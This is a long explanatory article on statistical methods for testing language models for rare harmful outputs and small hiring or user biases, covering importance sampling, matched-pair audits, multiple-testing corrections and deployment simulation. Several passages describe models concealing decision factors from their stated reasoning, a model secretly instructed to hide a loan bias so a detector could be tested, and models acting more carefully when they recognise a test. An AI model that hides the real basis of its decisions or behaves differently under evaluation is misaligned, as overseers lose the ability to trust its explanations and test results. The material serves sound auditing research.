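Real prompts do not come from templates, and the number of possible inputs is enormous. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simplified version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using three tiny models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random token sequences, and the rare event was a particular token being the model's top choice for the next token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

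"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the target token more likely, with activation extrapolation, which does not need to find any input that triggers the event. The best version of activation extrapolation records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record in two, and recombines halves from different inputs as if the two halves were independent. This turns about 65,000 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

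Importance sampling did best. On the four-layer model, the better of its two versions had an average loss of 1.48, where zero is perfect. That loss corresponds to an underestimate by a factor of about 4 or an overestimate by a factor of about 11. Activation extrapolation scored 2.16, and always guessing the best constant, a stand-in for ordinary sampling, scored 2.62.

These scores overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, criticize this step and compare the methods without it. They find that importance sampling over inputs often returns zero for the rarest events, while activation extrapolation tends to overestimate their probabilities.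 A tester looking for catastrophic failures may prefer an overestimate to an estimate of zero.

#### Making the model itself more likely to fail

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, look for rare responses to a fixed query. They first showed that checking a single response to each query can miss harmful behavior. They gave five small open-weight models, all trained to refuse harmful requests, 313 such requests with no tricks to get around the refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each one 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

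To avoid running every query 10,000 times, Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. They sample from this version and weight each harmful response by how likely the original model is to write it, relative to the unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely to write a response, that response counts as one-hundredth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, though each was tested on only 20 leading questions.

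Small changes in a request's wording had large effects on the estimated probability of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each request. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was less than one in a million for the original and 19% for the riskiest rewording. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when thousands of users make the same request in their own words.

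These estimates could replace the single-sentence proxy in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. Angell and colleagues tried this by using 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst-query risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was much easier than forecasting a real deployment, because the unseen set was little more than twice the size of the test and contained rewordings of the same requests.

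The method requires access to the model's weights and, as Yang and colleagues point out, examples of the rare behavior to build the unsafe version. They train the unsafe version to move toward the behavior without any examples. For some artificial events with known probabilities below one in 10 million, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. Their largest model had only about 2.6 billion parameters. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model without building a second one, repeatedly shifting effort toward partly written responses that seem likely to end in failure.

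### What the tester must know beforehand

All these estimates apply to a particular distribution of queries. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but deployment queries change as attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model. In the mixed-language example, if such queries made up one in 1,000 real queries instead of one in 10,000, the failure rate would be ten times the estimate, and running more test cases would not correct the error.

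Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, encountered this limit with a method that needs no access to a model's weights. They break a rare event into more common steps. For example, if one in ten responses reaches a certain length, one in ten of those reaches a longer one, and so on, then one in a million responses reaches the sixth length. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote extremely long responses. But the prompts were artificial, and the estimates changed substantially depending on how the researchers generated those prompts. Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as rates in real use. OpenAI's simulation study started from real conversations, but it loses precision when a behavior is very rare.

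The tester must also define the behavior well enough for a grader to recognize it. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) says that a tester must define failure, among other things, before making claims about future use. Importance sampling can find rare instances of a known kind of failure, but it cannot estimate the rate of a kind nobody has thought to look for.

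### Why these methods rarely help with a slight slant

The screening model's bias is hard to detect for a different reason. The bias is a small change in the average rejection rate across all applications. Rejections are already common, so making them more common in the test gains little. Testing the applications most likely to be rejected doesn't help either, because an unbiased model would almost certainly reject some of them too.

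Detecting a small bias also requires much more precision than estimating the rate of a rare failure. An estimate within a factor of ten can guide a decision about a failure that might occur once in a thousand or once in a billion responses. But to distinguish a pass rate of 50.0% from one of 49.5%, a tester needs the error in each estimate to be well below 1% of the rate.

Importance sampling can help if the bias is concentrated somewhere the tester can identify. If the screening model's whole bias fell on a tenth of the vacancies, the tester could detect the 5-point gap there with about 1,600 applications per group, compared with 157,000 when sampling from all vacancies. Multiplying the measured gap by one-tenth would give its contribution to the overall average. If the bias were spread evenly, testing only those vacancies would not reduce the number of applications needed.

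## Matched-pair tests of models before release

In a matched-pair test of the screening model, the detail that differs between the two copies of an application is usually the applicant's name. Suppose 1,000 pairs give these results:

| | Second group's copy passes | Second group's copy fails |
|---|---|---|
| First group's copy passes | 475 | 25 |
| First group's copy fails | 20 | 480 |

The model passes 500 of the first group's copies and 495 of the second's, which are the pass rates in the running example. If the model had no systematic bias, each of the 45 discordant pairs would be equally likely to favor either group, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test checks whether the split is too uneven for that. With *b* discordant pairs favoring the first group and *c* favoring the second, the tester calculates:

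(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in about 5% of tests. Here the value is (5 − 1)² / 45, or 0.36. More than half the time, a fair coin tossed 45 times would give a split at least as uneven as 25 to 20. With 20,000 pairs in the same proportions, the split would be 500 to 400 and the value would be 10.9, which is strong evidence of a bias.

The main advantage of this design is that it identifies the cause of a gap. Unlike a gap in an employer's records, a gap between matched copies can only come from the detail the tester changed. The test also takes little computation, since 20,000 pairs require only 40,000 short answers, and no real applicant loses an interview. A company can repeat it after each stage of training to find out which one introduced a bias.

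### How small a bias the largest résumé audits can detect

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran one of the largest tests of this kind for *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The two candidates in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The models answered yes or no to whether the employer should call each candidate. Thirteen of the models also judged 48,048 pairs in which one candidate had a male name and the other a female name.

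The table shows four of the results for race. A positive gap favors White names. The last column is calculated from the published counts using the sample-size formula for matched pairs.

| Model and release year | Only White name passed | Only Black name passed | Gap (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 0.70 |
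| GPT-5.4-mini, 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-4-31B, 2026 | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 0.27 |

An audit of this size can therefore detect a bias like the screening model's, though sometimes barely. This audit had at least an 80% chance of finding a half-point race gap in nine of the 14 models, and a half-point gender gap in all 13. Using each job posting in four pairs hardly reduced the precision.

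GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favored White names. Nine later models favored Black names, and four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training reversed the bias. This is plausible, but they had only one model from 2023 to represent the older generation.

GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is larger than the 1.6 percentage points that economists found by sending fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, but how much a gap changes a candidate's chances depends on the base rate. GPT-3.5-turbo passed 91% of candidates, so the gap lowered a Black-named candidate's chances by only about 2%. In an older experiment in Boston and Chicago, employers called back so few applicants that a gap of 3.2 points gave White names 50% more callbacks.

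Of the four models without a clear gap, GPT-5.4-mini and Llama-3.3-70B would pass an equivalence test with a margin of half a point, because their entire confidence intervals lie within that distance of zero. Claude 3 Haiku and gpt-oss-120b would fail it, because their intervals extend to gaps of 0.73 and 0.61 points in favor of Black names.

Names can affect individual decisions even when the gap between groups is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different decisions in 1,775 pairs (7.4% of the total), although the researchers had set the temperature to zero to remove random variation. These differences favored each group about equally often. McNemar's test measures only the imbalance, so it can miss harm to individual candidates whom the model rejected because of their names.

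### What realistic context changed

The prompts in that audit gave the employer's name, the job title, the location and the date, but no description of the work. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that adding context can produce a bias in a model that seemed to have almost none.

One study tested eight models on 111 real résumés (120 in some runs) from the information technology category of an existing collection. Each résumé appeared with Black and White, male and female names, and every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, average race gaps in interview rates were below about 2 percentage points. Gaps rose to as much as 12 points when the prompt added a description of the employer from its public careers page and, in some runs, told the model to accept only the top 10%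 of candidates. Where a clear bias appeared, it favored Black over White candidates and female over male ones. Deleting the passages about diversity from the description of Meta left gaps of similar size.

The published results for two models, averaged over the four instructions, show how much the setting mattered. The gaps are in percentage points in favor of Black candidates.

| Setting | GPT-4o: accepted | GPT-4o: gap | Gemini 2.5 Flash: accepted | Gemini 2.5 Flash: gap |
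|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 75% | 1.1 | 80% | 0.5 |
| Meta's description added | 59% | 6.6 | 49% | 8.4 |
| Same, with brief reasoning before the answer | 80% | 3.8 | 87% | 0.1 |
| Same, with reasoning and a top-10% rule | 20% | 4.6 | 47% | 7.4 |

Karvonen and Marks write that reasoning before the answer eliminated the bias until they added the top-10% rule. That fits Gemini better than GPT-4o, which still had an average gap of 3.8 points. Acceptance rates may partly explain the effects of context, which they describe as unpredictable. When a model accepts almost everyone, few candidates are close enough to the borderline for a name to change the decision. Gemini's gap was large when it accepted about half the candidates and nearly disappeared when it accepted more than 80%. If an employer interviews one applicant in ten, a test in which the model accepts eight in ten may miss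 most of the bias.

This experiment was far too small to detect the screening model's bias. With 222 race pairs, one discordant pair changes the gap by 0.45 points. If 5% of pairs were discordant, the minimum detectable effect for one instruction would be about 4 points. Averaging over four instructions lowers that somewhat, but the error bars are calculated as if the four runs were independent, even though they reuse the same résumés. The larger gaps are still hard to dismiss because they recur across models and employers, and testing thousands more pairs with the simple prompt would not have revealed them.

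The wording of a job posting can reverse a bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language led models to favor non-White candidates, while language about cultural fit put them at a disadvantage. A test that mixed both kinds of posting could find an average gap near zero and miss both effects.

Reading the model's reasoning did not reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender was changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. Arcuschin and colleagues built their automated search to find such unstated influences.

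### Swapping names in real conversations

Most people use a chatbot for their own tasks, so a bias may affect the user instead of a job applicant. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) studied this at OpenAI in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, where "first-person fairness" means fairness toward the user. ChatGPT can store a user's name and, at the time, had access to it in about 15% of chats. The researchers could therefore take a real request and generate new answers as if the user had a different name.

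"First-Person Fairness in Chatbots" used 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT subscribers, written in late 2023 and early January 2024, along with public collections of chats. It tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, and compared two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. It used only the first message of each conversation, because a different answer would have changed what the user wrote next.

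No single decision marks an answer as biased, so GPT-4o graded the answers in pairs. For each request, it judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. The grader did not see which name had produced which answer. In earlier trials where it did, it labeled almost any difference a stereotype.

Hiding the names also let the researchers separate bias from random variation. One user had asked for "5 simple projects for ece", an abbreviation that can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model chose between the two meanings by a coin toss for everyone, a quarter of pairs would give education to the woman and engineering to the man, and another quarter would do the opposite. Eloundou and colleagues subtract the second rate from the first:

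net rate = stereotyped pairs − reverse-stereotyped pairs

In the coin-toss case, the net rate is zero. In the actual test, the mix of answers differed between Ashley and Anthony, but changing "5" to "some" removed the difference.

The subtraction also cancels the grader's false flags if they are equally common in both directions. Stereotypes that the grader misses still make the measured rate too low.

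On randomly chosen chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. Rates were higher on open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2% when users asked for a story, while every other model stayed below 1% on all tasks. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences in answer quality between genders or races. They also tested four models before and after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers. The final versions had roughly a third to a twelfth as much measured bias.

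A rate below 0.1% could still affect many conversations. If ChatGPT had used a stored name in 15% of the 18 billion messages it handled each week in mid-2025, a net rate of 0.1% would have meant 2.7 million stereotyped answers a week. This is a rough upper estimate, since it applies results for older models and first messages to all later traffic.

The researchers compared the grader's ratings with those of people from varied backgrounds. For gender, the correlation across 50 pairs of answers was 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For race it was weaker, at 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White. The gender result is encouraging, but the researchers chose those 50 pairs to cover the full range of ratings. The grader could agree with people on clear stereotypes and still be inaccurate on ordinary chats, where fewer than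 one pair in 1,000 adds to the net rate.

The grader also checked for differences that need not be harmful. It rated answers to female names as using simpler language in 52.1% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. No individual user would notice such a slight slant. However, the grader's judgments of simplicity correlated with people's at only 0.48, so readers might not have recognized the difference even when comparing both answers.

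#### What later system cards report

OpenAI still uses a version of the test in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The version in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compares only male and female names, using just over 600 prompts that OpenAI chose because GPT-4o-mini had shown high rates of bias on them. GPT-5.4 Thinking did about as well as its two predecessors or slightly better.

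OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives scores of 0.0093 for GPT-5.2 Instant, 0.0072 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.0101 for GPT-5.5 Instant, where lower is better. OpenAI divides the raw result by ten to allow for the difficulty of the prompts. That adjustment is too crude to compare the scores with the 2024 rates, so they do not show that bias has grown since then.

The newest of the three models scored 40% higher than the one before it. OpenAI reports no statistically meaningful difference because the confidence intervals overlap, but two results can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, and a prompt-by-prompt comparison would usually be more sensitive. In the same system card, OpenAI applies an exact McNemar's test to disallowed content but not to bias.

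### What a swapped name can miss

A tester may unintentionally change more than one attribute. A name, for example, can suggest religion and age as well as race and gender. Eloundou and colleagues used 320 names for their racial comparisons. Using many names averages out the peculiarities of individual names, but not an association that most names in a group share.

Karvonen and Marks met the same problem when they replaced candidates' names with membership of a college alumni network. Models favored candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory, but the colleges also differ in prestige and academic focus. To check whether race was responsible, the researchers used separate examples to identify patterns in the models' internal activity associated with race and gender, then suppressed them. The gap shrank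 sharply, which is good evidence that race played a part, though not that it was the only influence.

A name swap can also change too little. Eloundou and colleagues note that people from different groups write differently and ask about different things, and their test holds all of that fixed. The screening model might treat two names identically and still give lower scores to a writing style more common in the second group. A model that recognizes an artificial application as a test may also be more careful than it would be with a real one.

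### Compressed versions of a tested model

Companies often compress a model before releasing it. The usual method, quantization, stores the model's internal numbers less precisely so the model can run on cheaper hardware. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that companies usually test the full-precision model and assume that the results still apply to the compressed one.

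That assumption is unsafe for small biases. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the gap between groups in how often a model gave a favorable outcome. For one Llama model, the gap was 6.1 points before compression. Compressing its weights to 8 bits changed the gap to 0.6 points with one method and 13.8 with another. Other models often changed less, and on a different test, which compared answer probabilities, the effect was below 2%. Even a much smaller change than Llama's could create or hide a half-point gap.

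Ferrara compared several open-weight models at different levels of compression. The models still refused harmful requests and chose unbiased answers to multiple-choice questions. But when he asked open questions in eight languages, a separate grader found stereotypes in about 24% to 27% of the answers. This narrow range is a reason for caution about attributing the stereotypes to compression. Ferrara says it is uncertain whether more compression reliably means more bias, and that the answer depends on the grader. His evidence better supports the claim that short tests miss stereotypes in longer answers than the claim that compression causes them.

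A tester can apply the matched-pair method to compression by giving the same prompt to the original and compressed versions of a model. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) does this, counting answers that change from unbiased to biased and from biased to unbiased. In that study, the compressed models' responses kept only about 30% to 50% of the original sequence of words.

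Ferrara recommends that test reports state the model's exact precision, because the usual labels understated compression by a factor of 3 to 14 in the cases he examined. For the screening model, repeating the 20,000-pair test on the compressed version would take another 40,000 short answers.

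## Testing for many possible biases at once

A tester rarely has only one bias in mind. The screening model might react to an applicant's name, age, hobbies or writing style, and each possibility needs its own test. Suppose a tester draws up 1,000 candidate biases, of which 20 are real, and tests each with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. On average, the results would be:

20 real biases × 0.80 = 16 true findings

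980 absent biases × 0.05 = 49 false findings

Three-quarters of the 65 reported biases would be false positives, even though every test met the usual standard. The share of false positives depends on how many of the candidates are real. If 200 of the 1,000 candidates were real, the tester would expect 160 true findings and 40 false ones.

### Two corrections for many tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each candidate then needs a p-value below 0.00005, where the p-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if the bias does not exist. This keeps the chance of any false finding across the 1,000 tests to at most 5%. But with the same sample, the power of each test would drop from 80% to about 10%, so the tester would find only about two of the 20 real biases.

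To get the power back, the tester needs more data. A measured gap now has to exceed 4.06 standard errors instead of 1.96, so the sample must grow by a factor of:

(4.06 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 3.1

Finding a half-point bias when 5% of matched pairs are discordant would take about 48,000 pairs per candidate, instead of the 15,700 needed for a single test. The sample needed per candidate rises slowly as the list gets longer. It is 1.7 times the single-test sample for ten tests and about five times for a million. Large effects often remain significant after the correction without extra data. The shift of about 5 points that Temkit found in models' verdicts did so in 10 of 12 models.

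The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported biases that are not real. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, times the false discovery rate the tester will accept. The tester then finds the last p-value on the list that is within its limit, and reports that candidate and all those ranked above it. With ten candidates and a rate of 5%, the results might look like this:

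| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | No |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 to 10 | above 0.05 | 0.035 to 0.050 | No |

The tester reports the first five, including the fourth, whose p-value was above its own limit. With the Bonferroni correction, the tester would use a limit of 0.005 for every test and report two. With no correction, the tester would report six.

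In the example with 1,000 candidates, Benjamini–Hochberg needs about 2.2 times the original sample to find 16 of the 20 real biases, with fewer than one false finding on average. It suits a first search, when someone will check each result before acting on it. Bonferroni is better when one false report could do serious damage, for instance if a regulator is about to accuse a named company. Benjamini–Hochberg's 5% rate applies only to the whole list, so if the tester published just the findings about race, more than 5% of those might be false. The standard version of the procedure can also fail if the tests depend on one another in unusual ways.

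### An automated search for hidden biases

Arcuschin and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction in their search for biases that models leave out of their stated reasoning. They tested models on hiring, loan approval and university admissions. For each task, they sorted the inputs into ten groups of similar cases and gave three cases from each group to o3, an OpenAI model, which proposed attributes that might sway a decision. Because o3 did not see the tested models' answers, chance patterns in those answers could not influence its proposals.

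This produced 647 candidates, of which 321 remained after filtering. The researchers removed 91 as duplicates and another 235 because a second model judged that too many of their paired inputs differed in more than the intended attribute.

For each tested model, they then dropped any attribute that the model cited as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary responses, and they applied the same limit to its responses on discordant pairs. Some of the excluded effects were large. For example, moving a job candidate's address from a distant country to the employer's city raised acceptance by 20 percentage points, but this effect was excluded because the models openly discussed distance. The results therefore cover only hidden influences, not all the biases in these models.

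For each remaining attribute, Arcuschin and colleagues began with 200 matched pairs and added more in stages, applying McNemar's test after each stage. With five evenly spaced checks, each at the 5% level, the overall false positive rate would be about 14%. To prevent this, they used O'Brien–Fleming limits, which are very strict early and relax as data accumulate. For a single test at the 5% level, their formula gives a p-value threshold of about 0.0001 after a quarter of the data and 0.006 after half. They also stopped testing an attribute when its chance of reaching significance fell below 1%. Stopping early cut the cost of the study by about a third, to roughly $5,000, or $97 for each bias found.

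The search found 52 biases in the seven models, using between 766 and 2,500 pairs for each. The biases ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4. Every gender bias favored women, and every racial or ethnic bias favored minorities. Two models also approved more loans when the applicant wrote formally. Some of the 52 overlap, because the search tested the same attribute in several ways, for example by changing a pronoun or a first name.

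To test the search, the researchers secretly instructed one model to decide loans according to a particular attribute and to hide this in its reasoning. The search caught 34 of 40 such biases. This is encouraging for large biases, but the researchers told the model to "always" approve or reject, so the result is little evidence of whether the search would catch a bias of half a point.

#### Why a third of the intervals include zero

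Only 35 of the 52 biases (67%) have published 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, even though all 52 passed a test much stricter than the 5% level. This is probably because the intervals ignore the pairing. The researchers calculated them with the Agresti–Caffo method, which is meant for two separate groups.

The model QwQ-32B, for example, favored candidates with Spanish skills by 4.0 points. The published interval runs from 0.3 to 7.7 points, which barely excludes zero, yet the p-value from the paired test is below one in a million. An interval consistent with that p-value would run from about 2.4 to 5.6 points. The published intervals are therefore too wide, and those that include zero are not a good reason to doubt the corresponding findings.

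#### What the search could not find

Arcuschin and colleagues calculate a minimum detectable effect of 4.6 percentage points for 1,600 pairs, 20% of them discordant, at a corrected significance threshold of 0.001. They found smaller biases where samples were larger or corrections milder, and in some cases probably because fewer pairs were discordant. Under favorable conditions, with 2,500 pairs and only 5% discordant, the minimum would be about 1.8 points. Even then, the search would have only about a 1.5% chance of detecting the screening model's half-point bias.

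### Why reported biases tend to be too large

Tests with low statistical power overestimate the biases they detect. A stricter significance threshold makes this worse, because a small bias then passes only if chance inflates its estimate even more. If the tester with 1,000 candidates applied Bonferroni without collecting more data, the two or so real biases that passed would look about 60% larger than they are, on average. With the tripled sample, the average overestimate would be about 7%. Stopping as soon as a result becomes significant also inflates estimates, because the test tends to end when the estimate is high by chance.

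Arcuschin and colleagues suggest reading their effect sizes as lower bounds, because their strict limits suppress borderline detections. This is a good reason to think that more than 52 biases exist, but it doesn't show that the biases they found are larger than reported. Reporting only the biases that pass strict limits tends to inflate their estimated sizes.

The researchers reran some of their hiring tests with newly written variations of the same applications. Four attributes that had shown significant hidden biases of 2.8 to 5.1 points in the main results averaged only 1.6 points in the rerun. Five attributes that had not been significant averaged 2.0 points. The rerun used a different model from the original findings, with its randomness turned off, so selecting for significant results may explain only part of the drop. Still, the rerun shows that biases that were not significant in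 the first test are not necessarily smaller than those that were.

A tester can correct the exaggeration by measuring each selected bias again on fresh data. The luck that helped a bias pass the first time does not affect the second sample, so the new estimate is not inflated. The second sample has to contain new applications, not new runs of the old ones. The tester also has to report every new estimate, including those that fall to zero.

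Fresh data can also reduce the number of pairs the search needs. Suppose the tester first runs all 1,000 tests without a correction, using 15,700 pairs each, and then retests the 65 or so findings on three times as many new pairs each. The Bonferroni correction in the second round only has to cover those 65 tests. The tester would confirm about 15 of the 20 real biases, using 19 million pairs in total. Applying Bonferroni to all 1,000 tests from the start would find 16 but need 48 million pairs.

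### Tests that allow continuous checking

O'Brien–Fleming limits work when the tester knows in advance how much data will arrive. A company monitoring a deployed model may want to check every day, with no planned end. If it keeps calculating an ordinary p-value, it will eventually report a bias even if the model is unbiased.

Testing by betting lets a tester check the results repeatedly without raising the false positive rate above 5%. The tester starts with an imaginary dollar and, for each discordant pair, bets a tenth of the current stake that the model favored the first group. The stake grows by 10% if it did and shrinks by 10% if it did not. If the model has no bias, these bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester looks. Reaching $20 therefore counts as a finding at the 5% level.

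In the screening example, 5% of pairs are discordant, and 55% of those favor the first group. The stake would reach $20 after about 600 discordant pairs on average, or 12,000 pairs in all. Splitting the dollar to catch a bias in either direction raises the total to about 14,700 pairs, close to the 15,700 that a fixed test needs for 80% power. The number of pairs needed varies a great deal from one test to the next, and choosing the ideal bet, here a tenth, requires already knowing the size of the bias. Practical methods have to adjust the bet as the data come in.

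#### Detecting changes in a model's behavior

Continuous checking is useful because models change after a test. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five providers choose startups to invest in, and repeated the test over 13 months. Founders from elite universities received more money in every round. In the last round, the difference was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and business pitch after correction for multiple tests. But in the one model still available under the same name a year later, the bias had shrunk to about four-fifths of its earlier size.

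*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) applies testing by betting to this problem. The original and current versions of a model answer the same prompts, and a scoring program rates each answer for a trait such as toxic language. A small neural network learns from earlier scores how the two versions differ and places bets on the next batch. To ignore unimportant changes, the tester sets a tolerance, which shrinks the stake by a fixed factor after every prompt.

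Richter and colleagues based their tolerances on measured differences. The strictest was 0.0038, the distance between the toxicity scores of Llama 3 under two settings for picking words. The loosest was 0.076, the distance between Llama 3 and a version trained to refuse less. Each test used up to 4,000 answers from each version. At the strictest tolerance, the method detected all five versions of Llama 3 that had been further trained on other tasks. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 answers, it detected almost 80% of even the smallest changes caused by training that removed safety behavior, with false positives below 5%. It needed only about 100 answers to detect a large difference in translation quality.

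Those sample sizes are too small to detect a half-point bias, and the tolerance can prevent the test from detecting one at all. Suppose an update lowers the screening model's pass rate for the second group by half a percentage point, and the old and new versions disagree on 5% of applications. The best possible bet adds an average of about 0.00025 per application to the logarithm of the stake, but a tolerance of 0.0038 subtracts 0.0038. The stake would therefore shrink toward zero however long the test ran. It would grow only if the pass rate changed by about 2 percentage points or more. To detect shifts as small as half a point, a tester would need a far lower tolerance, and even with a tolerance of zero, the test would need more than 10,000 applications.

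Richter and colleagues also point out that the test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts never set off. How to set a tolerance for several behaviors at once is still an open question. And because the method compares a model with its earlier version, it cannot detect a bias that both versions share.

#### Watching many groups at once

A company might want to monitor the screening model separately in 250 occupations. In a betting test, the Bonferroni correction raises the target from $20 to $5,000 in each occupation. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) show in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* that this correction wastes evidence when many groups share a bias. Multiplying the stakes together detects a shared bias much faster, but it works badly when only a few groups are affected, because losing bets in the other groups reduce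 the product. They instead split the money evenly between the average of the stakes and their product.

In simulations with 250 streams of data, this balanced test was nearly as fast as the best alternative whether few or many streams were biased. When three-quarters were biased, it raised an alarm within about 50 observations per stream. The simulated biases were 20 times as large as the screening model's, so testing that model would take far longer. An alarm would show only that at least one occupation has a bias, so the company would need further tests to find out which.

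### Missed biases and false alarms

A stricter p-value limit reduces false findings but makes the tester miss more real biases, unless the sample grows. Arcuschin and colleagues tested 281 attributes on loan decisions by a small Google model, Gemma-2-9B, so each p-value had to be below 0.00018 to count as significant. The model approved women 2.2 percentage points more often, with a p-value of 0.003. That would have been strong evidence in a study of gender alone, but it was above the limit here. The researchers conclude that demographic biases reported in an earlier study do not appear in this task. That conclusion is too strong, because their test could easily have missed those biases. The one attribute they report as significant, a lower ratio of loan to income, has a published p-value of 0.001, which is also above the limit.

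The right balance depends on the consequences of each mistake. Missing the screening model's bias would mean 25,000 extra rejections a year, while a false finding at the search stage leads to one more round of computer tests. This favors a loose limit for the search and a strict one for confirmation. Confirmation matters because a company that retrained an unbiased model to remove a gap that was only chance could create a real gap in the opposite direction.

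Testers can also improve the balance by removing weak candidates before they look at any results, because a shorter list needs a milder correction. However, they will miss any real biases among the candidates they removed.

### Biases that nobody tests

No correction helps with a bias that is missing from the list. In the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, o3 read only 30 inputs per task, and the hiring task used a single job description, so the search could not have found a bias that affects only applicants for nursing jobs. The researchers also could not test some of the listed biases in isolation. To make a candidate look older, their method added jobs from decades earlier, which also added experience. They had to drop that test, so the hiring results don't show whether the models discriminate by age.

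An auditor can search more flexibly by choosing each new case based on earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical test based on betting to control the false positive rate even when the auditor does this without a fixed plan. The auditor looks for any large enough group of cases on which the model performs below a chosen standard. In some experiments, 20 observations were enough to reach a conclusion, though only a large failure could be detected with so few.

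If the auditor finds nothing, the result shows only that this way of searching did not uncover a failure. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing such an audit can establish that no failing group exists, but only if the search would eventually find any that existed, and only as the amount of data grows without limit. They warn against making broad claims when the auditor is weak. Replaying ordinary conversations, as OpenAI did, can at least bound how common unforeseen behaviors are.

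## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

A company that already runs a chatbot can test its next model by having it answer conversations that users had with the current one, instead of inventing test prompts. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the method, applies it to the GPT-5 series, and compares its forecasts with what the models did after release.

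### From old conversations to a forecast

1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent traffic. They keep each conversation up to the sampled message and delete everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next response. Any earlier responses from the old model stay in place.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
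4. The researchers add any important discoveries to their list of behaviors, then freeze the grader's instructions for each one so that they cannot adjust the measure later.
5. The graders label the new responses. The share they flag is the forecast of each behavior's prevalence.
6. After release, the same graders label a sample of the new model's real responses.

The 1.3 million conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 behaviors, from producing hateful content to inventing tool results.

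The sample covered only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files. At least one of these exclusions would probably apply to a résumé-screening service, so its operator would have to replay job applications the service had already processed.

### Large changes and small ones

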